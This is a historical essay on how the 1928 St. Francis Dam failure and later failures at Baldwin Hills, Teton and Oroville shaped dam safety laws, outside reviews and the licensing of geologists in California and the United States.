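By then the new law had been in force for a month. In early November the State Engineer appointed a panel of six under Jack Savage, the chief design engineer of the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that built dams in the West. Three of the six were geologists: George Louderback, who had served on the St. Francis commission; Charles Berkey of Columbia University; and Ira Williams, a consultant from Portland. On November 26 they reported that nobody could build the dam "without creating a menace to life and property". The county cancelled the contract on December 8.

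The district had already spent $3 million when work stopped, according to Rogers. The National Park Service puts the county's loss at nearly all of a $4.5 million investment. A county supervisor later went to prison for taking an $80,000 bribe from the contractor to speed up approval of its claims for extra payment.

The National Park Service suggests that the state may have averted a disaster far worse than St. Francis. That is possible, but the state condemned the site only after a landslide, when doing so took less courage. The State Engineer's decision in 1935 is better evidence of how the law worked. The county had switched to rockfill dams, and he rejected one of its designs for the largest of them, even though no landslide had prompted him to. The county had to submit a design he would accept, and it finished the dam a few years later.

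Half of the San Gabriel panel were geologists because the State Engineer wanted them at a site where the rock was plainly the problem. He was using his discretion to hire consultants, so another official could have appointed six engineers instead.

### The reviews of Mulholland Dam

The Hollywood dam that had served as the model for St. Francis stood directly above a populous part of Los Angeles and had been named for Mulholland since late 1924. After St. Francis failed in March 1928, the people living below the Hollywood dam wanted its reservoir emptied or the dam removed.

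The city had its dams reviewed soon after the collapse, and the early reviewers found Mulholland Dam safe. Residents didn't trust reviewers the city had picked, so they asked for a "wholly independent review". In the spring of 1929, the city lowered the reservoir to calm residents, against the wishes of its water bureau.

In January 1930 the state used its new authority to convene a panel, again chaired by Savage, with Louderback and Berkey as geologists. The city responded in March by appointing its own board, which included Harvey Van Norman, who had been Mulholland's deputy and then succeeded him. Another board followed in 1931, and then a separate report on the geology of the foundations. Rogers calls the dam the most peer-reviewed in America.

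The state panel's conclusions of June 1930 are not entirely clear. Rogers says in one passage that its report was openly critical and embarrassed the city, but in another that it called the dam safe. There he also repeats a rumour that Savage privately explained the real shortcomings to Van Norman. He writes that every panel, including Van Norman's, found that the dam had too little protection against uplift to be stable with a full reservoir. The majority of the 1931 board thought the base was too narrow and wanted the spillway lowered by 35 feet.

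The city gave in and limited the reservoir to 54 percent of its capacity. In early 1934 it piled about 300,000 cubic yards of earth against the downstream face of the dam, which still stands, and it later planted trees on the earth.

It is hard to say how much of this the law accomplished. The state could now send in people who didn't work for the city. But it took years of pressure from residents as well, and Rogers describes the city as bowing to that pressure rather than obeying an order. The reviewers found two defects, uplift and a narrow base, that outside engineers could also have found in the plans for St. Francis.

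### Why the law passed so quickly

Seventeen months was about as fast as the legislature could reasonably have moved. It met in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so the 1929 session was its first after the disaster. It had also passed the 1917 law in the first regular session after Lower Otay. But the 1929 law went unusually far. It took away the big cities' control of their own dams, which the legislature had let them keep in 1917 even after 38 people had died.

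It helped that California could act alone. The state regulates dams under what the *Water Code* calls "the police power of the state", meaning a state's general authority to protect life and property, and it needed nobody else's agreement to use that power on a city. Hoover Dam, by contrast, involved a river shared by several states, so the project had to go through Congress, where its supporters introduced the bill in 1922 and got it passed only in December 1928. California's State Engineer's office had also been approving plans for years, so the legislature could enlarge it, which is easier than creating a new regulator.

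The legislators could also point to a clause in the 1917 act that had exempted the city from outside review of the St. Francis Dam. Engineers disagreed about what caused the failure and which end of the dam went first, but the exemption had prevented an outside review in either case. By 1929, according to the National Park Service, engineers broadly agreed that the state had to regulate all dams, "municipal as well as private". *1928 Dam Failure* (2018), by the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, also traces the lack of outside review to the exemption. People could support removing it without agreeing on the geological cause of the failure.

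The Reclamation Board had already recommended state supervision of planning, construction, maintenance and operation in 1916, and the 1929 law covers almost exactly the same activities. Similarly, a registration bill had already passed both houses, and a lobby had organised two days before the flood. This closely fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because the disaster led legislators to pass a supervision proposal that was thirteen years old and a registration proposal that was four years old.

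The role of the city's liability is harder to establish. Los Angeles accepted responsibility early. Claimants filed for 336 deaths and 62 disabilities, and the city settled most of these claims out of court within about a year. Rogers writes of thousands of wrongful death suits, which is hard to reconcile with the death toll. The National Park Service, following the historian Charles Outland, puts the settlements for deaths and property at about $8 million and the total cost to the city at about $13.5 million, including the lost dam and a new power station. Rogers's figure of $14 million in damages probably refers to the same total.

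These payments meant that nobody had to spend the next few years in court proving who was at fault, and they showed other cities how much an unreviewed dam could cost. But there is no direct evidence that they won votes for the bill. Los Angeles's strong desire for Hoover Dam may have mattered more. In May 1928 senators from Arizona and Utah were blocking that project, partly on the grounds that the same people were behind St. Francis, so the city had good reason not to be seen resisting inspection. Rogers names the societies that fought the registration of engineers but no opponent of the dam law.

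## How geologists came to be required

Neither of California's 1929 laws required dam owners to hire a geologist, but the practice spread anyway. Rogers writes that geological advice on dams was almost absent in the 1920s and commonplace in the 1930s. His claim about the 1930s is better supported than his claim about the 1920s. A general legal requirement for geologists came much later, in response to houses sliding down hillsides.

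### Geologists on dams before 1928

Penning's 1880 textbook was English, but American students had their own by 1914, when Heinrich Ries of Cornell and Thomas Watson of the University of Virginia published a long textbook of engineering geology. By then Charles Berkey of Columbia University had spent years advising New York City on the Catskill Aqueduct, which carries water from the mountains under the Hudson River to the city. The engineers needed to know how deep the solid rock lay beneath the river and whether it would hold a tunnel full of pressurized water. Berkey published a book-length account of the geology along the route in 1911. So at least one big city was relying on a geologist for a difficult water project well before Los Angeles chose the St. Francis site.

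The federal government was studying rock closely too. In the spring of 1920, Homer Hamlin led the first surveys for a dam in two gorges of the Colorado River, Boulder Canyon and Black Canyon. Hamlin had trained as both a civil engineer and a geologist, according to Rogers in *Hoover Dam*, and had once been city engineer of Los Angeles. Between January 1922 and April 1923, US Reclamation Service crews on barges tied to the canyon walls drilled dozens of holes into the bed of Black Canyon and found that gravel and boulders filled the channel to an average depth of 120 feet. Los Angeles surveyed St. Francis during the same months and seems to have relied only on its ten shallow holes.

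Dam builders could drill a site without hiring a geologist. An engineer, Walker Young, directed the drilling in Boulder Canyon, and engineers may have done much of the geological work on dams in the 1920s the same way, collecting the rock and judging it themselves.

Mulholland certainly judged it himself. Jones (1928), in *Report to Arizona Gov. George W.P. Hunt on the St. Francis Dam*, records that someone at the inquiry asked him whether he had employed geologists to study the ground under the dam. He answered "No". He didn't claim to be a geologist, he said, but he had drilled 53 miles of tunnels through those hills, and "a man learns something about rock" that way. (This is compatible with his story about Branner, who had looked at the canyon years before anyone planned a dam there.)

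"All but absent" therefore fairly describes Los Angeles, and perhaps many other cities and private companies, but it is too strong for New York or the Colorado River. Builders could get geological advice if they wanted it, but they faced no pressure to ask.

Engineers and officials still did not consistently consult geologists just after the collapse. Of the four investigating panels whose members Jones names, the Governor's commission and the district attorney's panel each had two geologists, while the panels for the city council and the county supervisors had only engineers.

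### The board for Boulder Canyon

Congress required geologists within eleven weeks of the disaster, but only for one dam, a huge one proposed for the lower Colorado River. Representative Phil Swing and Senator Hiram Johnson of California had been trying to get it approved since 1922. Arizona opposed their bill mainly because of how it divided the river's water. Members from other regions disliked spending $125 million, a record federal appropriation, on a project that would mostly benefit southern California.

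The St. Francis failure gave these opponents a new argument. Arizona's governor, George Hunt, sent Guy Jones, a state legislator, to Los Angeles in late March to investigate. Jones reported the district attorney's finding that the city had built the dam "without a sufficiently thorough examination and understanding of the foundation materials". Arizona's representatives then used his report in the congressional hearings to argue that Congress had not taken enough care over the Boulder Canyon site either.

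Senator Henry Ashurst of Arizona and others warned that the planned dam would be far larger than St. Francis and hold back 1,000 times as much water, on foundations no better. *Reclamation of the Arid Lands* describes this as an effort to frighten people. The figure was also too high, since the planned reservoir of 26 million acre-feet was closer to 700 times the size of the one at St. Francis. But newspapers as far away as New York repeated the warning, and according to the National Park Service, the Wall Street Journal was among those citing the disaster as a reason to abandon the project.

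The House passed the bill in late May. (Rogers gives May 15, but Voteview's *70th Congress > House > Vote 53* records a May 25 vote on a motion to send it back to committee.) Ashurst then held it up in the Senate with a filibuster. On May 29 Congress adopted a joint resolution as a compromise. *State of Arizona, complainant v. State of California*, a volume of exhibits from a later lawsuit over the river, reprints the resolution.

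The resolution required the Secretary of the Interior to appoint "five eminent engineers and geologists", including at least one Army engineer, active or retired. They were to examine the site, review the plans and cost estimates, and advise him before December 1 on the dam's safety and feasibility. Under another clause in *State of Arizona, complainant v. State of California*, construction could not begin until the board had approved the plans.

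That comes close to a specialist requirement in the strict sense. The dam could not go ahead without the approval of a board that, on a natural reading, had to include geologists. The review was also independent and bound the federal government, which California's law could not do. But it covered only one dam, and the drafters don't seem to have thought of it as a rule about geologists. The official title of the resolution, U.S. Congress' *Colorado River. S. J. Res. 164*, and its clause about approving the plans both refer only to a "board of engineers".

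The Secretary appointed two geologists, Berkey and Warren Mead of the University of Wisconsin. The engineers were William Sibert, a retired general who had helped build the Panama Canal; Daniel Mead, also of Wisconsin; and Robert Ridgway, who had worked on New York's Catskill Aqueduct.

Rogers says that the board was unusual in having two geologists, and that it had them because investigators had blamed the St. Francis failure on the dam's foundations. The resolution doesn't mention St. Francis, and it covers economics as well as safety, so it was plainly also a response to complaints about the cost. But a comparison with an earlier board supports his explanation. In March 1927, a year before the collapse, the Interior Secretary had appointed five advisers to study the development of the Colorado. They were a former Interior Secretary, a serving governor, a former governor who had also been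 a state engineer, a senator and a Stanford professor, William Durand, who wrote most of the report. Rogers doesn't describe any of them as a geologist. The bill, the river and the opponents were much the same in 1928, and the main new fact about dam foundations was the St. Francis failure.

This panel, the Colorado River Board, reported at the start of December 1928. It concluded that a dam in Black Canyon was feasible but that engineers should build it "on conservative if not ultra-conservative lines", because a failure would probably destroy Needles, Yuma and several other towns. It also asked for expensive changes.

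| | Existing plans | What the board recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest pressure on the foundation | 40 tons per square foot | 30 tons per square foot |
| Tunnels carrying the river around the site during construction | 100,000 cubic feet a second | At least 200,000 |
| Spillway | 110,000 cubic feet a second | More than 160,000 |
| Estimated cost | $125 million | $165 million |

Most of these changes dealt with floods, which was engineers' work. The geologists' influence probably shows more in the lower foundation pressure and in the board's reasons for preferring Black Canyon to Boulder Canyon. Black Canyon's rock had fewer joints and open fractures and seemed to let less water through. One hole drilled to 557 feet below the river's low-water level passed through only andesite, a volcanic rock. But the board was endorsing a site that others had found, since Hamlin had picked out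 Black Canyon in 1920 and the government's preliminary design of 1924 was for a dam there.

The board was also less independent than it looked. Its technical adviser was Elwood Mead, who ran the Bureau of Reclamation, the agency whose design the board was reviewing. Its members decided that they could judge only the proposed project and not an alternative plan, which disappointed Arizona. Still, they showed some independence by raising the estimated cost by almost a third.

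The Senate approved the bill on December 14, less than two weeks after the report, with only 11 votes against. President Coolidge signed it a week later. The board kept reviewing the design, and in April 1930 it recommended making the dam another 25 feet taller to hold more floodwater. In a note to Jones's report, Rogers says the St. Francis failure brought the project far more scrutiny than it would otherwise have had, and he gives Arizona some of the credit. That seems right, although Arizona was pursuing its interest in water.

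### A custom spreads in the 1930s

In 1929 the American mining engineers' institute published *Geology and Engineering for Dams and Reservoirs* (Berkey, Bryan and colleagues, 1929), a volume of papers on the geology of dam sites. Its topics included leaking reservoirs, the examination of sites, and the effect of small geological details on a dam's safety. Berkey's own paper discussed a geologist's responsibilities on an engineering project. The title of another, "More and Better Geologic Data for Use in Hydraulic Projects", suggests that its author found the existing data inadequate.

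*Disappearing practice opportunities* describes several of these papers as models that defined the role of the engineering geologist. It also points out that many other dams had problems at the time. Table Rock Cove Dam in South Carolina and Pleasant Valley Dam in Utah had problems in May 1928, as did Lafayette Dam near Oakland in September. Five more followed by the end of 1930, counting the cancelled San Gabriel project. Engineers who took up geology in these years therefore had many reasons besides St. Francis, though none of the other cases killed nearly as many people.

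A memorial to Berkey, reproduced in Berkey Archives (2015), describes a "sudden demand for geological advice in engineering" and credits him with leading the field in the era after St. Francis. It also mentions the many great dams, aqueducts and bridges being built at the time. Hoover Dam was to be about three and a half times as tall as St. Francis, and a dam of that size puts far more weight and water pressure on the rock, so engineers would have needed more geology in the 1930s even if St. Francis had held.

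The disaster affected practice partly because men who had investigated it, and had seen what bad foundations could do, went on to oversee the largest dams of the next decade. The Bureau of Reclamation set up its own standing board of consultants, which approved the final plans for Hoover Dam in March 1931. Its first three members were A. J. Wiley, Louis Hill and David Henny. According to Jones's lists, all three had served on St. Francis panels, and so had Elwood Mead.

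All three were engineers, however, so three years after St. Francis, the federal agency that built the biggest dams in the West still had no geologist among its regular outside consultants, although two had already advised it through the Colorado River Board. Berkey joined the consulting board later, during the roughly ten years in which it reviewed Grand Coulee, Shasta, Friant and many smaller dams.

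The same few geologists served on several panels. Berkey sat on the Boulder Canyon board in 1928, the San Gabriel panel in 1929 and the Mulholland Dam panel in 1930. Louderback served on the Governor's commission and then on both California panels. These appointments are good evidence that geologists had become usual on the largest and most controversial dams, but much weaker evidence about ordinary irrigation dams. Rogers's "commonplace" is probably right for large dams, but it is harder to establish for small ones.

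### Landslides in Los Angeles

After the Second World War, builders in Los Angeles cut thousands of house lots into the hills. To make a flat lot on a slope, a builder digs into the uphill side and often piles the loose soil on the downhill side. If the rock layers tilt downhill, the cut can remove the support for the layers above, which may then slide once rain soaks in. The loose soil can also slump if the builder hasn't packed it properly. An engineer can calculate whether a slope will stand, but only after someone has worked out which way the layers tilt and whether there is an old slide underneath.

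The city began to regulate hillside grading in 1952, after winter storms sent mud and debris through hillside neighbourhoods, and tightened the rules substantially in 1963. These rules brought geologists into routine construction, including work on a single family's house.

Los Angeles now requires a licensed soils engineer and a licensed engineering geologist to carry out the exploratory work on all hillside grading, unless the Department of Building and Safety waives the rule (*Rules and Regulations for Hillside Exploratory Work*, 2023). The Los Angeles Municipal Code also gives the engineering geologist a role in inspecting larger grading jobs in progress, along with the civil engineer and the soils engineer.

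Mulholland could build the 205-foot St. Francis Dam for Los Angeles without a geologist, but the city now generally requires one even for a homeowner grading a hillside lot. This requirement is fairly strict because it names the expert, applies to a whole class of projects, and lets the city refuse a permit to anyone who ignores it.

The waiver lets the building department decide that a hillside doesn't need a geologist. The 1929 dam law also gave the State Engineer some discretion, but it required a geologist only if he decided that a dam needed one.

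### The geologist's licence

Such city rules raised the problem of who counted as a geologist. Racca, who works for the state licensing board, writes in *50 Years of Protecting the Public* (2021) that unqualified people were doing questionable geological work and that local governments had a patchwork of licensing requirements. Racca adds that consumers wanted help with geological hazards, especially landslides in southern California. On August 1, 1968, Governor Ronald Reagan signed Assembly Bill 600, which created a State Board of Registration for Geologists.

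Accounts differ slightly on the dates. *Board of Registration for Geologists and Geophysicists* says the bill created the board in 1969, perhaps because it started work then. The California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *History of the Board* puts the first geologist's licence in the 1970s. But *A Current Review of Geological and Geophysical Registration in California* says licence number 1 went to Wesley Bruer on December 12, 1969, which is more convincing because it gives a name and an exact day.

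The state created two levels of qualification. A geologist needs a licence to practise independently and can then apply for certification as an engineering geologist. *Section 7842* of the California Business and Professions Code (2017) requires seven years of professional geological work for certification. One way to meet the specialist part is to spend at least three of those years under a certified engineering geologist or a licensed civil engineer. Allowing civil engineers to supervise was practical at the start, when there were no certified engineering geologists.

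State regulations, which the industry association CalGeo reproduces, define engineering geology as applying geological knowledge so that the factors affecting "civil engineering works are properly recognized and utilized". This definition covers dams as well as houses. But the 1968 licensing act exempts civil engineers from registering as geologists for work that falls within civil engineering. The engineers' registration law of 1929 had already included foundations in that field, and the 1968 act did not change this.

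California still licenses geologists. By about 1994 it had licensed some 6,000 geologists and certified more than 2,000 engineering geologists. In the 2000s the legislature abolished the separate board for geologists but moved its duties to the engineers' board, which now administers the *Geologist and Geophysicist Act* (California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists, 2018).

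Other states followed slowly. About 20 regulated the practice of geology by the mid-1990s, and *A Current Review* predicted that all the most populous states would do so before 2000. New York did not start licensing geologists until 2016, more than a century after it had hired Berkey to help bring water to New York City. Roughly 30 states now license geologists.

### What dam regulators ask for today

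Licensing rules determine who may sign a geological report, but they don't require one. For most non-federal dams in California, that requirement comes from the state's Division of Safety of Dams, which inherited the State Engineer's powers. Its own engineering geologists review plans alongside its engineers.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses most non-federal hydropower dams, requires owners of larger dams to hire an independent consultant for periodic safety inspections. The consultant must be a licensed engineer. Geologists join the team when the condition of the dam or its foundation requires their expertise.

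In both systems the regulator can largely decide how much geology a particular dam needs, a power close to the one California gave its State Engineer in 1929. In practice, it is hard to imagine either regulator approving a large new dam without a geologist's report on the site. For dams, the requirement rests more on what regulators expect and what engineers consider normal than on a statute requiring a geologist for every dam.

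### How much of this St. Francis caused

The disaster's clearest direct effect was the Boulder Canyon board. Arizona used the disaster as an argument in Congress, the resolution followed within weeks, and the board included geologists, unlike the previous year's board. The California panels of 1929 and 1930 also resulted from the disaster, because the state could not have sent them in under the old law.

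The St. Francis failure probably changed custom too, but that effect is harder to measure because New York already used a geologist, dams were getting bigger, and several other dams failed or nearly failed at about the same time. A reasonable guess is that St. Francis brought geologists onto large dams some years sooner and made it embarrassing to leave them out. The custom also lasted longer than the public's alarm. Los Angeles voters refused to fund the Colorado River Aqueduct in 1929, with the disaster fresh in their minds, but approved it overwhelmingly two years later. By then, the engineers who had walked over the wreckage were on the federal boards.

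The case that St. Francis led to the licensing of geologists is much weaker. The licence came forty years later, and Racca attributes it to landslides and unqualified practitioners, without mentioning dams. California's legislators had a good opportunity to license geologists in 1929, when they registered civil engineers, but they didn't take it. Builders of large dams also hire geologists in states that still have no licence, so licensing can't be why builders started hiring them.

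Rogers thinks an ancient landslide helped destroy the dam, but he didn't publish that argument until 1992. The lawmakers of 1968 were worried about more recent landslides, which had damaged houses winter after winter. The people who lost money were ordinary buyers with no engineering department to advise them. In Kingdon's terms, these landslides were closer to an indicator than to a focusing event. The repeated losses led to a stricter and more general rule about geologists than the dam failure had, even though the failure killed more than 400 people.

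## Later dam failures and the rules they added

Dams kept failing after 1929, including some that geologists had studied closely. Lawmakers and agencies responded to five later cases with new rules. The table gives the main change after each case and how long it took.

| Event | Deaths | Gap | What followed | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baldwin Hills, Los Angeles, December 1963 | 5 | State supervision did not cover whole reservoirs | State authority over off-stream reservoirs and reservoir basins | 21 months |
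| Lower San Fernando, Los Angeles, February 1971 | None from the dam | Earth dams that could liquefy in an earthquake | New analysis of similar dams; flood maps | About a year for the map law |
| Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, February 1972 | 125 | No national inspection of non-federal dams | Federal inspection law | Six months for the law, nearly six years for the main inspections |
| Teton, Idaho, June 1976 | 11 | No routine outside review at the agency that built it | Outside review; federal guidelines | Seven months for the review policy, three years for the guidelines |
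| Oroville, California, February 2017 | None | Inspections that missed old design flaws | Emergency plans; more frequent inspections | Four months for the plans, a year for the inspections |

### Two more failures in Los Angeles

The Baldwin Hills Reservoir stood on a hilltop in Los Angeles. It was off-stream, meaning it didn't sit on a river. The city's water department built it between 1947 and 1951 on an active fault. Ralph Proctor, who designed it, had worked on the St. Francis Dam as a young engineer. The engineers and geologists involved disagreed about whether the fault mattered. Proctor went ahead, relying on a lining of compacted soil to keep water out of the ground. The state inspected and approved the work.

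On December 14, 1963, the lining failed and water began to leak through the Baldwin Hills Dam in California. The dam breached about three hours later, at 3:38 p.m., killing five people and causing about $11 million in damage, according to *Baldwin Hills Dam (California, 1963)*. A television helicopter broadcast the collapse live.

California Department of Water Resources (1976) traces the next change in the law to the Baldwin Hills failure. From September 17, 1965, the state had authority over off-stream storage and "the entire reservoir basin". The *Water Code* section on the state's general powers, amended that year, covers "dams and reservoirs". The wider authority suited the Baldwin Hills case, which had started with movement in the ground under the water. But it might not have prevented the failure, since the state's reviewers had already approved the design.

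Experts argued for decades about why the ground had moved. Some blamed nearby oil extraction, while consultants for an oil company blamed the weight of the reservoir. The legislature extended supervision long before the debate ended because, as in 1929, it could do so without settling the cause.

Mulholland's bureau had started building the older Lower San Fernando Dam in 1912. Workers had washed much of its soil into place with water, a cheap method called hydraulic fill that can leave loose, wet sand inside a dam. When an earthquake struck on February 9, 1971, the sand lost its strength and the upstream side slid into the reservoir, taking the crest with it. Only about five feet of broken earth remained above the water. Officials evacuated about 80,000 people.

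Engineers had usually checked such dams by treating an earthquake as a steady sideways push, which ignored that shaking can make wet sand behave like a liquid. California required owners to reanalyse their hydraulic fill dams with better methods, and in 1972 the legislature required maps of the areas that dam failures would flood. *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, a study based partly on interviews with former dam engineers, counts this near-failure and the Teton failure as the two events that changed the design of earth dams in the 1970s.

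### Buffalo Creek and a law without money

California's 1929 law applied only within the state. On February 26, 1972, a dam made of coal waste gave way above Buffalo Creek in West Virginia. The flood destroyed communities along 16 miles of valley and killed 125 people.

In August 1972 Congress passed the National Dam Inspection Act, which authorised the US Army Corps of Engineers to list the country's dams and inspect the non-federal ones. The Corps made the list, but Congress didn't fund a full inspection programme. After the Kelly Barnes Dam in Georgia failed in November 1977, killing 39 people, President Carter ordered the Corps to start inspecting the most dangerous dams.

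By 1981 the Corps had inspected about 8,800 dams and judged roughly a third of them unsafe. It could report an unsafe dam to the state, but it couldn't make a private owner repair it. The president had signed the 1972 law soon after the disaster, but making dams safer took longer.

### What the geologists knew about Teton

The US Bureau of Reclamation finished the Teton Dam, a 305-foot earth dam in eastern Idaho, in November 1975. It collapsed on June 5, 1976, while the reservoir was filling for the first time. Workers noticed muddy water below the dam between 7 and 8 that morning, and by noon the reservoir had broken through.

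The flood displaced about 25,000 people. Most accounts give 11 deaths, but *Failure of Teton Dam* (Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues, 1976), the independent panel's report, gives 14. The toll depends heavily on which deaths are counted. According to *Teton Basin Project* (Stene, 1996), a history written for the Bureau, six of the 11 drowned, and the others include two people who had heart attacks and one who killed herself.

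The Bureau had studied the geology extensively. *Actions Needed To Increase The Safety Of Dams* (1977), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists 111 drill holes totaling 21,653 feet, more than eighty times the drilling that Los Angeles's records suggest for St. Francis. The holes showed that the canyon walls were volcanic rock full of open cracks. In one test, crews ran 450 gallons of water a minute into a single hole for two weeks, about 9 million gallons, without filling it.

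*Description & Background*, a page on the causes of dam failures, blames the collapse on a failure to investigate the site thoroughly. But the panel, Chadwick and colleagues, called the geological studies "appropriate and extensive" and blamed the design for not taking enough account of their findings.

Engineers can build a safe dam on leaky rock if they give the water a harmless way out, but the Bureau's designers relied on blocking it. A trial in 1969 had shown that the top 70 feet of rock on the canyon sides would take too much grout, the cement mixture that crews pump into cracks. So the designers had a deep, narrow trench cut through that rock and filled with compacted silt, and crews pumped a curtain of grout into the rock below.

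The silt was cheap because it came from nearby, but it was brittle and washed away easily. Crews packed it directly against the cracked rock without a filter (a layer of coarser material that lets water through but holds the soil in place). Water got into the trench and carried silt out through the cracks, leaving a tunnel that grew until the dam collapsed. Chadwick and colleagues couldn't tell whether the first leak went through badly sealed rock under the trench or through a crack in the silt, because the flood had swept away the evidence.

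### The warnings from outside

Time's *Teton* reported that geologists at the US Geological Survey, a separate federal agency, had noted in 1972 that Teton was in an earthquake zone. In January 1973, after construction had begun, they wrote in a memo to the Bureau that the "safety of Teton Dam project is of immediate concern". They worried about faults, landslides and whether the reservoir's weight would set off ground movement. That July they sent a draft report suggesting there might be a fault near the right side of the dam.

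The Bureau drilled one angled hole to look for the fault, examined the canyon walls and tunnels, and found nothing. It treated the report as information that needed no reply. A Survey official later told GAO that the Survey had not expected a reply and wasn't qualified to judge the Bureau's engineering.

The Survey's geologists were right to worry about the site, but mostly for the wrong reason. Chadwick and colleagues found no evidence that earthquakes played any part in the failure, and Bureau and panel officials found no sign of the suspected fault. The Bureau itself had recorded the cracks that destroyed the dam.

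Shirley Pytlack, a former Bureau geologist, came closer by saying before the collapse that the reservoir would not hold water. When a House subcommittee asked about this afterward, Harold Arthur, the Bureau's director of design and construction, answered that she had meant the reservoir would leak, not that the dam would fail. That may well be what she meant. A leaky reservoir wastes water, but it is dangerous only if the leak can erode the dam, which depends on design as much as geology.

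### Who decided at Teton

Engineers in Denver designed the Bureau's dams, and a separate construction office built them. According to *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, geologists explored the sites but had little say in design or construction.

When crews dug the trenches at Teton, they uncovered cracks several feet wide. The designers came up with ways to treat the trench walls, but the construction office objected to changing the trench, and design managers in Denver sided with that office. In 1974 someone proposed spraying the walls with concrete, and the Bureau rejected the idea without recording why. Crews also stopped sealing surface cracks above a certain height. The designers didn't learn of this until after the collapse, and field staff said the site's geologists had no part in the decision. The principal designer spent 16 hours at the site during construction.

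The Bureau was short of money for the dam. It expected benefits of only 1.55 times the cost, and former staff remembered constant reminders about the budget. Gilbert Stamm, who ran the Bureau, admitted to a Senate subcommittee that it had not given the trench gentler slopes because that would have cost more. The estimated construction cost was about $48.5 million, and the government eventually paid $322 million in claims.

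The Bureau had also had its own warning in September 1965, when its Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming nearly collapsed after water eroded the earth where it met cracked rock. Operators saved the dam by lowering the reservoir almost 4 feet a day. Kenneth Lane, a Corps engineer, visited that November and correctly described what had happened. The Corps's Kansas City district then added filters to the dams it was designing or building. But most of the Bureau's designers heard only that there had been an incident. The study of the three dams found some indication that people at the Bureau had deliberately hidden the details.

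The Corps built Ririe Dam about 30 miles from Teton, in a similar volcanic canyon and with a similar silt core. When excavation showed that the rock was worse than expected, the Corps delayed construction for a year, widened the core and treated the foundation much more thoroughly. This added more than $4 million to the expected cost of $11 million. Reviewers from headquarters had visited the site and asked for some of the changes. Ririe has performed well since.

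One pair of dams can't prove much, but the comparison is unusually close, and both agencies had geologists. The reviewers at Ririe worked for the Corps, so their review wasn't fully independent, but they hadn't drawn up the plans and had the authority to question them.

### A custom that lapsed

In the 1930s the Bureau used an outside board of consultants on Hoover Dam and other big projects, but by the 1970s it had largely stopped. GAO looked at five Bureau dams on which construction had started or finished and found that outside consultants had reviewed the overall design of only one. The Bureau had grown confident after more than seventy years without a collapse, and no law required it to keep asking for advice.

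Private electric companies faced a stricter rule than the federal government's main dam builder in the West. The Federal Power Commission, which then licensed non-federal hydroelectric projects, told GAO that it required applicants for major projects to hire an independent board to review the design.

California couldn't close this gap even within its own borders, because its law exempted federal dams. In September 1976 the state wrote to the Bureau that the earthquake standard for Auburn Dam, a 685-foot dam then under construction above Sacramento, was inadequate, and that it couldn't support construction until its own dam safety office was satisfied. If a city had been building Auburn, the state could have refused approval, as it did at San Gabriel in 1929, but it could only object to a Bureau dam. Arthur told the House subcommittee that the Bureau had never stopped a dam once construction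 had begun.

The Bureau changed quickly after Teton. In January 1977 it announced that outside consultants would review the designs of all its future major dams, although GAO found in April that it still hadn't added this to its written instructions. On April 23 President Carter ordered every federal agency responsible for dams to review its practices. The government issued common safety guidelines in 1979, and by 1980 the Bureau had made the changes the investigating panels recommended.

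GAO also wanted emergency plans. The Bureau had not helped the two counties below Teton prepare for a collapse, and one sheriff delayed warning people because the call from the dam hadn't sounded urgent. Both sheriffs told GAO that flood maps would be useful. California was already preparing such maps for its newer dams.

### Oroville

Oroville, in northern California, is the tallest dam in the United States. On February 7, 2017, a large hole opened in the concrete chute of its main spillway. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, and the lake rose until water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water eroded the bare hillside below so fast that on February 12 officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave, but the dam held and nobody died.

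The state supervised Oroville, and the dam's federal licence required regular inspections by outside consultants. Before construction, the project's geologists had described weathered rock along the line of the spillway, but the designers assumed that the concrete would rest on sound rock. Parts of it instead rested on ground that could wash away.

In its January 2018 report, the independent investigation team blamed long-standing failures by the dam's owner, its regulators and the wider profession. Inspectors had seen cracks in the chute and water running from its drains for decades and had come to regard them as normal. Nobody had gone back to compare the original design with the geological records. In 2005 environmental groups had asked federal regulators to require concrete on the hillside below the emergency spillway, but the regulators decided it wasn't necessary.

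The California Department of Water Resources owned the dam, and the state's dam regulator was a division of the same department. That weakens the claim that the state's review was independent, but it can't fully explain why the regulator missed the problem, because the federal regulator and the outside consultants missed it too.

In June 2017, California required flood maps and emergency plans for all the dams it supervised except those posing little danger. A law passed early in 2018 required yearly inspections of the more dangerous dams and required the state to update its inspection methods with outside advice. The California Department of Water Resources' *Division of Safety of Dams* lists proposed changes to those methods and a technical advisory panel to consider them.

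### Did regulation reduce failures?

At least 12 British dams had failed and killed people by 1863, and in 1864 the failure of the Dale Dyke dam near Sheffield killed 244 more. A bill requiring independent approval of dams lapsed when the government changed. Parliament didn't pass an effective law until 1930, after a dam failure in Wales had killed 16 people in 1925. That law required a qualified engineer to supervise construction and an engineer from an official panel to inspect each large reservoir every ten years. No dam failure has killed anyone in Britain since the law took effect.

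Dam failures in California killed more than 400 people between 1916 and 1928. The worst failure of a state-supervised dam there since then seems to be Baldwin Hills, which killed five people.

These comparisons probably exaggerate what the laws did. Engineers learned a lot about soil, floods and earthquakes over the same period, and would have built better dams anyway. Better warnings save lives without preventing failures. St. Francis also accounts for most of California's earlier death toll, which would be 38 without it.

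The Bureau's 50 years without a collapse are weak evidence that outside review made its dams safer. It had one collapse in its first 74 years, at Teton in 1976, and has had none since. If outside review had changed nothing and collapses had kept occurring at random at the old rate of one every 74 years, the expected number over the next 50 years would be 50/74, or about 0.68, and the chance of having none would be e^−0.68, or about 51 percent.

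The inspections are better evidence. Officials in California in the 1930s, and across the country around 1980, found serious faults in about one dam in three, and owners repaired many of them. Without those repairs, at least one of the dams would very likely have failed. Teton had no outside design review, and Georgia had no dam safety law when Kelly Barnes failed. This is also some evidence that oversight prevents failures, though small, neglected dams like Kelly Barnes would be riskier under any system.

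### Who oversees American dams now

The United States still has no single dam regulator. States oversee most of the country's more than 90,000 dams, though Alabama had no dam safety law at the start of the 2020s. Federal agencies oversee their own dams, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses hydroelectric dams, a job it took over from the Federal Power Commission. In 1996, 24 years after Buffalo Creek, Congress set up a national dam safety programme, which gives states money and training but has no authority to order an owner to repair a dam.

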